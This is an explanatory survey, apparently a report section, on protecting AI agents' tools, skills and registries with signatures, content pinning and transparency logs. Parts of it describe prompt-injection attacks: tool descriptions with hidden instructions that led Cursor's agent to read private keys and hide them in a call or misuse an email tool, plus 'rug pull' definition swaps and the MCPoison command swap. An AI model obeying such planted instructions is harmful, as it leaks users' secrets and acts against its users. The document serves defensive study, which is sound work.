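McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, wants the artifact itself to carry proof of which registry distributed it. Each registry has a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address. Suppose the company has written its own tool, `@accounts/pay-supplier`, and keeps it on a private registry:

1. The tool's author signs a manifest that contains a hash of the tool's contents.
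2. The registry verifies the signature, recalculates the hash and confirms that the author may publish under `@accounts`.
3. The registry adds a countersignature to a statement giving its own identity, the tool's name and version, a hash of the manifest and the time of acceptance.
4. The agent's software has a configuration file which says that only this registry may serve `@accounts`, along with a fingerprint of the registry's key. It looks for the tool nowhere else, and it rejects any copy with a countersignature from a different key.

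An attacker gains nothing by publishing `@accounts/pay-supplier` 9.0 on the public registry. Requiring a countersignature also makes a stolen publisher key less useful, because the thief must get a file through the registry before passing it off through a mirror. The checks take only a few milliseconds.

McCann is inconsistent about when the software verifies the countersignature. In one part of the paper, it does so on every installation; in another, it does so only in an optional strict mode. A real implementation would have to verify the countersignature on every installation.

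McCann compares the design with eight existing package systems on four features: required publisher signatures, a cryptographic identity for each registry, required countersignatures, and software that enforces all this for the user. None of the eight has all four.

| System | Signing of packages | Registry's own signature | What ties a name to a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Optional, through Sigstore | None | User's settings |
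| Cargo (Rust) | None built in | None | Only one registry |
| Hex.pm (Erlang, Elixir) | By the registry | Covers the registry's name | The signed name, but the user's software doesn't enforce it |
| PyPI (Python) | Optional, through Sigstore | None | User's settings |
| Go modules | None by the publisher; a public log lists checksums | None on the package | User's settings |
| Docker and similar | Separate tools | None | Registry's address in the image name |
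| NuGet (.NET) | By the author, with a certificate | Optional countersignature | Not enforced at installation by default |
| Maven (Java) | Optional, with PGP | None | User's settings |

NuGet comes closest. The comparison is a fair way to show that the combination is new but a poor guide to which system is safest, because McCann chose the features that define the new design. Cargo scores badly even though, by McCann's account, a system with only one registry can't suffer from dependency confusion. The table also omits Debian and other Linux distributions, which McCann acknowledges have signed packages at the registry level for decades.

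### What McCann's threat model leaves out

McCann's paper assumes that attackers can't break into the company's private registry server or obtain the private keys of legitimate publishers or registries. TUF's designers assumed the opposite. McCann says these threats need other defenses, but the threats include some of the most important ways to silently replace an artifact.

By default, the design stores a registry's private key on the registry's server. An intruder on that server could register a new publisher key for the author of `pay-supplier`, use it to sign a malicious version and have the server countersign it. The fingerprint would match the one in the agent's configuration, so the software would accept the file. Only a user who had separately saved the author's key would notice. McCann recommends keeping registry keys in special hardware. This would stop the intruder from copying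 the key, but not necessarily from using it, as Red Hat found in 2008.

The claim of protection against dependency confusion is also too strong. McCann argues that an attacker must both tamper with the user's configuration and obtain the registry's key, which gives

P(attack) ≤ P(configuration compromised) × P(registry key stolen).

The inequality doesn't hold, because the configuration file contains the fingerprint as well as the registry's address. An attacker who can edit the file, which the threat model explicitly allows, can replace both and then sign with their own key. Ruling out key theft makes the second factor zero, and so the calculated chance of an attack is zero, but this attack doesn't require stealing a key. McCann's suggestion of keeping fingerprints in a separate protected file would fix this and should be a requirement.

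Replacing keys is another weak point. When a registry legitimately changes its key, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software rejects everything until the user approves the new key. An attack would look the same, and a user who sees the warning after every routine change will probably learn to click through it. To keep old artifacts valid, the registry publishes a history of its keys, and the software uses the acceptance time in the countersignature to decide which key should have signed. Someone who steals a retired key can therefore backdate a countersignature to when the key was in use. The design also has no way to revoke a key, which McCann acknowledges and leaves to future work.

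TUF handles these cases better. The root holders sign the change of keys, so users don't have to judge it themselves. Once a key is removed from the root file, its signatures no longer count, whatever their date. McCann suggests using TUF inside each registry and countersignatures between registries, but warns that TUF-style key management would add a lot of complexity. The combination looks worth the trouble for a company whose agents use both private and public registries, because the namespace rule fixes which registry the agent asks and offline keys limit what an intruder at that registry can change.

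## The view that users should pin exact content

Publisher signatures and divided keys let new content through whenever the right people sign it. Supporters of pinning want the user to decide instead. The user records the digest of the content they approved, and their software loads nothing else under that name.

If the owner of a company's accounts agent saves an artifact's digest (7c1e) on Monday, and the registry delivers a file with a different digest (e40b) on Thursday, the load fails. An intruder at the registry can rewrite the file, its listing and its published digest, and sign them all with the registry's keys, but this doesn't change the digest saved on the company's own machines.

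A pin also stops two swaps that checking the publisher's signature would miss. Someone who steals Ledgerline's account or hijacks its build can publish a release with a genuine signature, but its bytes will differ from the ones the owner approved. Of the six routes, the changed remote service is the only one that a pin on the download does not stop, because there may be no download to hash. However, the pin also blocks Ledgerline's security fixes until somebody approves them.

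### What to pin at each layer

An agent loads several kinds of artifact, and a pin on one doesn't fix the others.

| Layer | Loose reference | Pin | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | A tag, such as `latest` | The image's digest | Anything the program downloads after it starts |
| Source code | A branch or tag | The full commit hash | The build that turns the source into a release |
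| Dependencies | A range of versions | A lock file with a hash for every package | Packages installed outside the lock file |
| Model | The repository's default branch | The commit hash of one revision | Files that the model's code fetches from elsewhere |
| Skill | The folder's name or link | A digest covering every file and its path | Web pages that the skill tells the agent to read |
| Tool definition | The tool's name | A digest of the whole definition | The code behind the tool |

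A version number is a weaker pin than a digest, because an attacker who can write to the registry's storage can change the bytes behind a version. Chi, in *Pin your MCP server versions*, complains that most getting-started guides for MCP servers give an install command with no version, and recommends adding one, or a digest for Docker images. Chi calls this "the entire fix", which is too strong for packages, since the advice pins them only by version.

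Dependencies are easy to forget. The invoice reader needs Scancore's image library, and installing invoice-reader 1.4.2 by name normally fetches the newest version of the library that Ledgerline allows. An approved tool can therefore be installed with a swapped library. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every package the tool needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. npm writes a lock file called `package-lock.json`, and Python's standard installer has a mode that refuses any package without a listed hash.

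For source code, LLMBase's *Pinner MCP* describes a tool that replaces the movable tags in a project's build instructions with commit hashes. The tool's own setup instructions run it from an image tagged `latest`, to which its developers automatically push updates. A project can therefore pin everything it builds with and still let outside developers change the pinning tool itself.

A skill needs one digest for the whole folder. The software hashes each file, lists the paths and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. An added `json.py` then changes the digest even if every original file is intact.

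### Why tool definitions need their own pin

Pinning the package doesn't pin the tool's description, because the agent requests the description from a running server, which can change the text at any time. Even a local program with a fixed digest may fetch its descriptions from the internet when it starts.

*MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, uses the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. The company also gave the Cursor code editor a tool for adding two numbers whose description contained hidden instructions to read the user's private login keys and pass them as an extra input. Cursor's agent followed the instructions, and the confirmation box showed a short summary of the call with the stolen key hidden from view.

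In a second experiment, the adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker. The agent then misused a separate, legitimate email tool, and the adding tool didn't have to appear in the user's log. One unpinned server can therefore make an agent misuse tools whose definitions haven't changed, so the user has to pin the definitions from every connected server.

The official MCP Registry can't supply these pins. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that none of the registry's 72,606 version records, collected in August 2026, contains a tool definition, because the record format has no place for one. Users who want to see an earlier definition need to have saved a copy themselves.

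It is unclear how often attackers use rug pulls. By April 2026, PolicyLayer, a security vendor, had found no publicly named victim of one in production. But the operators who added credential-stealing code to cloned skills also earned trust first. Victims would also have trouble proving that a definition changed if their software never saved the old one.

### Checking a definition before the model reads it

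A client, or a small program placed between the client and the server, can pin definitions as follows:

1. It requests the server's tool list and puts each definition into a canonical form, as AgentHub does with its manifests, with the fields sorted and the spacing fixed.
2. It hashes each definition, shows the full text to the owner, and saves the approved digest and text where the agent can't edit them.
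3. Each time it connects or fetches the list again, it repeats the calculation and compares the results with the saved digests.
4. It passes matching definitions to the model. If a definition has changed, or a tool is new, it withholds that tool and asks the owner.
5. If the owner approves, it saves the new digest. Otherwise the tool stays blocked.

On Monday the canonical form of the invoice reader's definition is:

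```
{"description":"Reads a scanned invoice and returns the supplier,
amount, due date and bank account.","inputSchema":{"properties":
{"file":{"type":"string"}},"required":["file"],"type":"object"},
"name":"invoice-reader"}
```

Suppose the digest of a pinned tool definition begins 3fa2. If someone later adds a sentence about format checking to the description, the new digest begins b81d, even though the name and input schema are the same. The client blocks the changed definition before the model sees it and shows the owner the added sentence.

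The order matters because a tool's description can influence the model as soon as it enters the conversation, even if the agent never calls the tool. New tools need the same treatment as changed ones, because otherwise the attacker could leave the invoice reader alone and add a tool called "invoice-format-check" with the same instruction in its description.

Working software already pins content. The PyPI page for *mcpseal* describes a free program that saves hashes in a lock file and blocks calls when a description or input schema changes. The survey *MCP-DPT* (2026) lists tool pinning among the functions of the scanner MCP-Scan.

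### Which parts of the definition to hash

The developer jkelly-dev1 tested this in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project, by making eight hostile changes and three harmless ones to tool definitions. Hashing only the name and description, after cleaning up spacing and unusual characters, caught one of the eight hostile changes. Hashing the entire definition, with fields sorted and internal references resolved, caught seven but also flagged a harmless spacing change. Because the hostile changes were hand-picked, the results can't be used to estimate how many real attacks a pin would stop, but they show that hashing only the name and description can miss changes that hashing the entire definition catches.

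One missed change used a feature new in the current protocol. Four words in the input schema make the client copy an argument, such as a password, into a web request header that intermediate servers can read. The description stays the same. Another change added invisible characters that make a description display in a different order from what the model reads. A client that strips such characters before hashing will not detect the change.

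No hash detected the eighth change because the attacker edited a document on another website that the tool's input schema pointed to. A client can avoid this by refusing to approve definitions that depend on outside documents.

Users can't rely on the model to catch what the pin misses. When jkelly-dev1 added a callback address to a tool's inputs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six, though it left the callback address empty.

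The client also has to match each saved digest to the right server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server reported the first one's name and sent an identical definition. A client that stored pins under the name a server reported treated the impostor as already approved. Storing them under the launch command or web address in the user's settings prevented this.

### MCPoison in the Cursor editor

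Cursor had a flaw of this kind, which researchers at the security company Check Point named MCPoison. A software project can include a file listing the MCP servers that Cursor should start, each with a name and the command that runs it. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that it tied the approval to the name and ignored later changes to the command.

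They added a harmless command to a shared project and waited for a colleague to approve it. Then they replaced it with one that gave them remote control of the colleague's computer. Cursor ran the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. An attacker needs permission to change the shared project or some other way to write to the file. Tenable, another security company, rates the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and reports no exploitation before the flaw was disclosed.

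Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on July 29. According to Charikov and his co-authors, any change to the entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request.

This is a sound fix for the configuration file, but it pins only the command. If the command installs `invoice-reader` without specifying a version, npm can deliver a new one while the entry stays the same. The server can also send new tool descriptions without any change to the entry. The package and the tool descriptions therefore each need their own pin.

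### ETDI's signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose combining pins with publisher signatures. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, schemas, version and required permissions. Any change requires a new version and a new signature. The client first verifies the signature and rejects the tool if it fails. It then looks up the last version the user approved:

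- If the tool is new to the user, the client asks for approval.
- If the version is newer, it asks again.
- If the version is the same but the hash has changed, it logs tampering and asks again.
- If the version is older, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.

When the invoice reader's definition changes, adding a signature to the pin lets the owner check whether Ledgerline's key signed the new text. The owner can then reject an unsigned change without reviewing it.

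But two of the client's rules are too lenient. ETDI forbids changing a definition without changing its version, so a mismatch within one version is always a violation, and the client should refuse it instead of asking the user, because asking gives the attacker another chance. Also, in the published pseudo-code, a client that only warns about an older version then saves it as the approved one, which would erase the record of the newer version.

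ETDI also wouldn't catch the rug pull that Bhatt and colleagues use as their example, in which a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version while new code on the server starts uploading the user's financial documents. They suggest including a hash of the tool's interface in the definition, but code can change behind the same interface, as Chen and colleagues found in non-malicious tools.

### NemoClaw's checks at launch

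NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw agents inside a restricted environment called a sandbox and pins the sandbox's container image. A file called the blueprint identifies the image by its SHA-256 digest, and an automated test stops developers from switching back to a movable tag, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*. At every launch, NemoClaw downloads the blueprint and verifies its digest too. If the check fails, NemoClaw stops the launch before creating any part of the sandbox, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Version and Verify Security Configurations*.

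NVIDIA claims in *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* that this makes silent image replacement "impossible". That is fair if the attacker controls only the image registry, but not if they can change the blueprint's source. NVIDIA wants its release tools to update the digest automatically, and those tools would also pin a malicious image. The digest rule also exempts images that users build themselves.

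NemoClaw's documentation shows why the recorded hash should be kept where the agent can't change it. The image includes a hash of the agent's configuration file, but by default the agent can write to both the file and the hash. NVIDIA acknowledges that such a hash doesn't protect against tampering, so NemoClaw doesn't enforce it. If an administrator makes the hash read-only and takes ownership away from the agent, NemoClaw refuses to start if the file doesn't match the hash.

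### No pinning rule in the MCP specification

MCP doesn't require any of this. In March 2026, *MCP-38* (2026) listed the protocol's lack of integrity checks for tool definitions as the weakness behind rug pulls, and reported that clients didn't alert users when definitions changed. The protocol's next revision, dated July 28, 2026, was still the latest in September (Granados, 2026). Its list of changes includes no digests, signatures, pins or renewed approval (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

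Some of the changes do affect pinning. Servers should now return tools in a consistent order, which makes lists easier to compare. The revision also removed the opening handshake between client and server, so a client can't run its check then and should run it whenever it fetches a list.

The server now sets how long a client may reuse each list. In jkelly-dev1's simulation, a client that accepted a five-minute lifetime made nine calls after the server had changed, while one that fetched the list at least once a minute made one. During the delay, the accounts agent would still have Monday's description, so Thursday's extra sentence couldn't reach the model, but the server might also have changed what the tool does. Clients should therefore set their own, shorter limit.

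The proposal SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool. It was still open on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a product that controls MCP traffic. Published digests would make pinning more convenient, but clients would still have to calculate their own, because a dishonest server could change a tool's description and keep sending the old digest.

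### Approving without reading

A pin detects a change, which a person then has to judge. If approval requests come too often, people will approve them without reading, including the one for the attacker's change. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to research on Android's permission requests, which favors clear wording and few interruptions. Kraishan found that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, which suggests that approval requests would be common.

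Better software can make pinning less work for users. Comparing content in a canonical form prevents alarms over reordered fields, and Cursor could do this to stop asking about added spaces. The client can also show only the words that changed. On Thursday, the accounts agent's owner would see a single new sentence about sending invoices elsewhere, which is hard to approve by accident. The approval request should go to the owner rather than to whichever clerk is waiting for an invoice.

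An owner who sees only the latest change may miss a gradual attack. *MCP-38* describes attackers who turn a good tool into a bad one through small steps, none of them alarming. The client should therefore also keep the text from the last full review and show the owner everything that has changed since.

Changes made in good faith can matter too. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks for a new code repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3 creates a public one and version 1.4 creates a private one. The tool's definition differs between the versions, so a pin would flag an upgrade or a downgrade. A careful owner would want to know about either.

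### When the first pin is already bad

Many pinning systems use trust on first use, which means they accept whatever they receive the first time and flag only later changes. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, commonly treats a new server's key this way. NemoClaw does the same with the programs inside its sandbox, hashing each one when it first runs. If the accounts department had installed the invoice reader on Thursday, it would have pinned the malicious version, e40b, and the pin would then have blocked Ledgerline's attempt to restore the good one.

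The objection is correct, but pinning still gives an attacker far fewer opportunities. An attacker who could otherwise act on any day the agent runs must instead compromise the tool before the user first installs it or approves an update. MCP Hangar's developers limit these opportunities further by rejecting automatic pins and requiring an administrator to approve each digest, though this helps only if the administrator inspects the content.

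A company should also have all its machines share one reviewed lock file, instead of letting each machine make its own first pin. If two hundred laptops each pin the invoice reader on the day they install it, an attacker has two hundred chances to get a malicious version pinned, rather than one. But the company has to restrict who can edit the shared file, because anyone with the access that MCPoison's attacker had could change the tool and its pin together.

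The first user can compare the digest with one from a source that the registry doesn't control, or check Ledgerline's signature if they already know whose signature to expect. If an attacker has taken over Ledgerline's account or build, the signature won't help unless the user also knows which releases Ledgerline intended to publish.

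## The view that every change should enter a public log

A company that installs the invoice reader for the first time on Thursday has no saved digest to compare with the file it receives. Earlier customers have saved digests, which all begin 7c1e. Supporters of public logs want everyone to be able to check files against that shared digest. They propose a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being detected by those who check it. Each release gets an entry, and users' software refuses any file that doesn't match one.

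The log records releases without checking whether they are safe. Someone who steals Ledgerline's account can still publish malicious code, but the release then has a permanent public entry that Ledgerline can see. Supporters accept that some attacks will succeed, as long as nobody can carry one out in secret.

Cox and Valsorda (2019) explain in *Proposal* why they chose this approach for Go, Google's programming language. They ruled out a single server that signs a certificate for every release, because an intruder could sign a malicious release and show it only to the target. They also considered having three or five organizations run separate servers and accepting a release when a majority agreed, but that would cost more, and an intruder who secretly took over a majority would still leave no trace. They therefore concentrated on making a compromise detectable.

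### How a Merkle tree makes a log checkable

The best-known transparency logs belong to Certificate Transparency, a system for the certificates that tie websites' domains to their keys. The logs list certificates publicly, so domain owners can find certificates they never requested. According to *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the system now protects billions of certificates. The entries in its logs form a Merkle tree, as they do in Go's log.

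The log's software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains:

leaf hash = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node hash = H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

H is SHA-256, and ‖ means "followed by". The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator periodically signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed tree head. Changing an entry changes every hash above it, including the root, so a signed tree head commits the operator to every entry and its position.

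To make the steps easy to follow by hand, suppose that hashes are only two digits long and that a node's hash is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. In this log of eight entries, entry 5 records that invoice-reader 1.4.2 has the digest 7c1e, and the entry's leaf hash is 61.

```
                          47  (root)
                  /                \
              54                      55
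           /      \                /      \
        51          43          26          11
       /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
     12    45    70    19    33    61    27    90
     #0    #1    #2    #3    #4    #5    #6    #7
```

The accounts agent's software has the signed tree head (eight entries, root 47) and wants to check entry 5. The log sends it an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, 33, 11 and 54. The software then works its way up the tree:

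1. The leaf hash, 61, has 33 on its left. 3 × 33 + 7 × 61 = 526, so the node above is 26.
2. That node has 11 on its right. 3 × 26 + 7 × 11 = 155, so the next node is 55.
3. That node has 54 on its left. 3 × 54 + 7 × 55 = 547, which gives 47 and matches the root.

An entry with the digest e40b would have a different leaf hash. If that hash were 88, the same steps would give 15, 22 and finally 16, and the check would fail. Under the toy rule an attacker could easily find another entry that leads to 47, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

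An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log with a million entries has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, its inclusion proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Zhang measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log with 10,000 entries.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the software last saw this log when it had six entries, and saved the root, 44. The log now sends it the hashes 54, 26 and 11. The software rebuilds the old root from the first two (3 × 54 + 7 × 26 = 344, whose last two digits are 44) and the new root, 47, from all three. Both calculations use the same hashes for the first six entries, so those entries can't have changed.

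### The Go checksum database

Google's checksum database for Go is the closest working model for agent registries. Go projects already had a lock file, called `go.sum`, with a digest for every module (Go's term for a package). It protected every download except the first one of each new version. The database fills that gap:

1. A developer adds a module version that isn't in the project's `go.sum`. The `go` command downloads it and asks the database for its digest.
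2. If the database has an entry for that version, it returns the entry. Otherwise it fetches the module itself, calculates the digest and adds an entry.
3. The `go` command checks that the entry is in the log, and that the log has only grown since the last signed tree head it saved.
4. It compares the entry with the downloaded file. If they match, it adds the digest to `go.sum`. If they don't, it stops.

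Every later download of a version by anyone who uses the database must therefore match the first digest recorded for that version. Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Authors don't have to sign anything, and even they can't change a version once it has an entry. The sites that host the code can withhold a module but can't substitute another. Organizations besides Google can run such a database, for example with pseudomuto's *sumdb*, an open-source server for the same protocol.

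If the database can't supply an entry, the `go` command refuses the module. Otherwise an attacker could block traffic to the database and deliver anything. But the rule causes trouble for private code. A company has to list its private modules as exceptions, and if it forgets one, the module's name goes to Google before the lookup fails. Names such as `pay-supplier` can reveal what a company is working on.

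The Merkle tree doesn't enforce the rule of one digest per version. A dishonest operator could add a second entry for the same version and direct a victim to it. But anyone checking the public log for duplicates could find the second entry.

### The invoice reader with a public log

Suppose an outside organization runs a log like Go's for the invoice reader's registry. The log recorded 7c1e when the first customer installed version 1.4.2, months before the attack. On Thursday the attacker puts e40b in the registry's storage. The accounts agent's software looks up the version in the log, finds 7c1e and refuses the file. A new customer's software does the same, although the customer has no saved digest and doesn't know who Ledgerline is.

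The same lookup catches a bad file from a mirror, even if it was signed with the registry's stolen key. It also catches a registry that sends e40b to only one customer. In all these cases the attacker leaves no new entry in the log, so the protection depends on software that refuses unlogged files. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) makes a related distinction between proving that nobody has tampered with a log's entries and proving that a search has found all of them.

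An attacker with access to Ledgerline's account can't reuse version 1.4.2 and has to publish 1.4.3, which gets its own log entry. The accounts agent's software will accept the new version if it updates automatically. The log gives Ledgerline a chance to notice the release but doesn't block it.

A registry could also log a digest of each tool definition, which would give users of the official MCP Registry the history that its records lack. This would work only for servers that send everyone the same definition, and it wouldn't reveal changes to a remote tool's code.

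### Split views and witnesses

A Merkle tree does not protect against someone who controls the whole log unless other people have kept its earlier roots. Zhang's system keeps a log on the user's computer, and Zhang acknowledges that a person with full access to the machine could alter the entries and rebuild the tree.

The operator of a public log can try a subtler deception called a split view, showing two users different histories. The accounts agent gets a tree with e40b in entry 5, while everybody else, including Ledgerline, gets the original. In the toy example, the two roots are 16 and 47. The operator has signed both, and every inclusion proof is valid against its own root.

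A log operator who shows one user a false history will find it difficult to keep up the deception. The user's software saves each tree head and asks for a consistency proof with the next one, so the operator has to show the false history to that user every time and to nobody else. If the operator makes one mistake, the check fails, and the two signed heads prove that the operator lied or lost control of the key. Cox and Valsorda made it harder to single out a user by letting users read the log through proxies run by other organizations, and by having their software fetch it in fixed blocks that don't reveal which tree head it saw last.

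An operator who makes no mistakes can still deceive a victim who never compares their view of the log with anyone else's. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* lets Go developers make this comparison. A developer uploads the latest tree head from their computer, and the service reports whether it is consistent with the history Source Spotter has recorded. This is useful, but few developers will remember to do it regularly.

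Witnesses make the comparison automatic. A witness is an independent party that confirms that a log has only grown and that everyone sees the same history. Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol by Syta and colleagues. A witness keeps the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only if the log provides a valid consistency proof between the two. Users' software rejects any tree head without enough witness signatures. In the toy example, a witness that signed the six-entry root, 44, can't sign the false history, whose six-entry root is 67.

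Users' software should require signatures from more than a bare majority of witnesses. An operator could create two histories by adding different new entries for different users, and an honest witness will sign only one of them. If there are *n* witnesses and the software requires *k* signatures, the operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both histories accepted. With five witnesses, the operator needs only one dishonest witness if the software requires three signatures, but three if it requires four. However, under the stricter rule, users can't get new entries when two witnesses are offline.

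### Monitors

Witnesses don't check what the entries contain, so they would sign a tree that includes a malicious release. A monitor has to find it by reading the log for entries that should not be there.

Ledgerline can best monitor the log entries for the invoice reader, because it knows what it has released. If version 1.4.3 appears on Thursday and nobody at Ledgerline published it, someone has stolen the account. The entry looks like a routine update to anyone else. If Ledgerline isn't reading the log, the attacker's release passes the log check on every customer's machine, and customers may trust it more than they would have without a log.

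Publishers can also watch for misuse of their signing keys. Sigsum is a log for signed checksums that lets a developer discover every signature made with their key. A signature the developer doesn't recognize probably means someone else can use the key, and the developer can learn this even if the attacker gave the signed file to only one victim. This works only if users' software requires a log entry, since otherwise the attacker can leave the signature out of the log.

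Most small publishers won't run a monitor. Cox and Valsorda suggested a service to notify authors when new versions of their modules appear, and hoped that organizations running proxies would also audit the log. An agent registry could send such notices by default. They should go to an address that can't be changed from the publisher's account, or someone who steals the account will redirect them before publishing.

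### Rekor and SCITT

Rekor, the log behind Sigstore's keyless signatures, records that a particular key signed a particular digest at a certain time, whereas Go's database records the one digest that belongs to a module version. Many people can sign files labelled as the invoice reader. Rekor shows who signed what, but users still need a rule about whose signature to accept.

Rekor is used every day through npm and PyPI. In May 2026, Figuera chose it as the first log for Sello, a proposed protocol in which services publish encrypted receipts of the calls that agents make to them.

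The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It became a Proposed Standard in June 2026 with the publication of *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). SCITT specifies how to log any signed statement about an artifact, such as a security scan, a release approval or a notice that support has ended. The log's operator verifies the signature, checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that stays with the statement, so a user can check it without contacting the log.

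The operator must also record the registration policy in the log so that auditors can check whether each entry followed the rules in force at the time. An agent registry could get Go's main protection within SCITT by using a policy that allows only one digest per version.

However, SCITT leaves many choices to implementers. Receipts must contain inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. A log must not show different histories to different users, yet Birkholz and colleagues leave the review of particular data structures to other documents. Users' software may also check a receipt without checking the publisher's signature on the statement. A company choosing an agent registry should therefore ask what its own software will verify, since SCITT compliance guarantees very little of that. As of May 2026, Figuera had found no SCITT working group draft that covered agents' tool calls.

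### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has the clearest example of a public log for agents. It ties each agent to an internet domain that the agent's operator controls. The agent's name contains its version number, as in `ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com`, so a new release needs a new name. ANS became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026 with eleven organizations involved, according to Rudra's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (2026). Its specification has seven documents, including some on auditing the log and monitoring agents' integrity, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the published specifications as drafts.

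GoDaddy, which sells domain names, runs ANS in production. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, an agent becomes active when it has a log entry. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* adds that each agent's page shows a summary of its Merkle proof.

| Service | Status in late 2026 | What it logs |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy's ANS registry | In production | An entry when an agent becomes active |
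| ANS reference software | Available for anyone to run | Each agent's history of registration events |
| AGNTCY's agent directory | Can check ANS identities | Relies on the ANS log for those checks |
| AGTP-LOG | Early draft | Agent identities, with witness and monitor roles left for a later version |

AGTP-LOG is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, where such drafts have no formal standing. The reference software's description on ecosyste.ms mentions SCITT receipts and tree heads in Go's format.

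In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April draft of the protocol by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), each log entry records the registration, renewal, deprecation, expiry or revocation of one agent version. It gives the agent's name and version, the operator, the fingerprints of two certificates and the domain records. It can also include a hash of the agent's card, but it has no digest of the agent's code.

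Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Under their rules, every change to an agent's software needs a new version number, a new certificate and a new log entry. But the supplier has to request these, so if it changes the model without registering a new version, the existing certificates still work and nothing new appears in the log. The logged data doesn't support the Linux Foundation's (2026) claim, made when announcing its plans for ANS, that users could verify whether an agent's code remains "authentic and unchanged". Courtney and colleagues claim only to prove which version the operator declared and when, and they leave checks on running code to future work.

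ANS protects better against a swapped agent card, provided that the agent's operator submitted the card for hashing. Monitoring services compare the live card and domain records with the log. They publish their findings but can't revoke an agent, and the registry must not act on a single monitor's report. These limits prevent a rogue monitor from taking agents offline, but they also slow the response to a real swap. The draft sets a target of 24 hours for detecting a change to domain records, and in that time the accounts agent could send many invoices to a false address.

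A client can verify an agent at three levels, and only the highest includes the log. If the client cannot reach the log, it checks only certificates and domain records, and notes the downgrade. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore avoid the log check. Cox and Valsorda removed this weakness from Go by making the software stop when it cannot reach the log. A client should do the same, at least for payments.

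One organization may run both the registry and its log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder there could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's roots on Hedera, an outside public ledger, following Snitker's draft *HCS-27 Standard*. This would expose a split view to anyone who compared their root with the ledger, but none of the three verification levels includes that comparison. Independent witnesses would be especially valuable for ANS because GoDaddy runs the production registry and its staff hold three of the five seats on the project's steering committee. After the first election, due within a year, no company may hold half or more of the seats.

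### When the malicious release is in the log

A log usually exposes a stolen account only after the attack has begun. Suppose the thief publishes invoice-reader 1.4.3 at nine o'clock, the accounts agent updates ten minutes later, and someone at Ledgerline reads the notice at eleven. By then the agent has been sending invoices to the thief for almost two hours. Users' software could refuse entries less than a day old. That would give Ledgerline time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

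The rule that the first digest counts can also help the attacker. If e40b is already in the registry's storage when the first customer requests version 1.4.2, the log records e40b and then rejects Ledgerline's genuine file for everyone. This is the same problem as a bad first pin, but it affects all customers at once. Ledgerline would probably discover it quickly, because its own downloads would fail too, and would then have to publish a clean copy under a new version number.

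A hijacked build is harder to detect. Ledgerline means to publish 1.4.3, and the log entry appears when expected, with the digest of the file that Ledgerline's own build service produced, so the monitor raises no alarm. The log will later help investigators establish which file went out and when. To catch the malicious code before customers load it, someone has to examine the finished file, or build the same source separately and compare the results.

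## The view that changes should be reviewed and recorded before release

Someone who steals Ledgerline's account can publish a release with a genuine signature and a proper log entry, and Ledgerline may notice only after customers have installed it. Supporters of audited change control want the registry to hold back each new version until it has identified who made the change and someone else has approved it, and to keep a lasting record of both.

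Suppose the thief uploads invoice-reader 1.4.3 with the extra sentence about sending every invoice to an outside address. The approver compares it with 1.4.2, sees the sentence and rejects the release. The approver can catch the same change from a dishonest publisher. The approver can also catch it from someone who hijacks Ledgerline's build, but only by examining the finished package as well as the source code. The main argument for review is that signatures and logs would not stop any of these releases.

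Review offers less protection against an attacker who writes e40b directly to the registry's storage, because that attacker never asks for approval. The accounts agent's software could refuse any file without an approval record, but an intruder who controls the registry could forge one. To prevent this, the approver would have to sign each record with a key kept off the server. The operator of a remote tool can also change its code without submitting anything for review.

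### Change control in NIST's catalog

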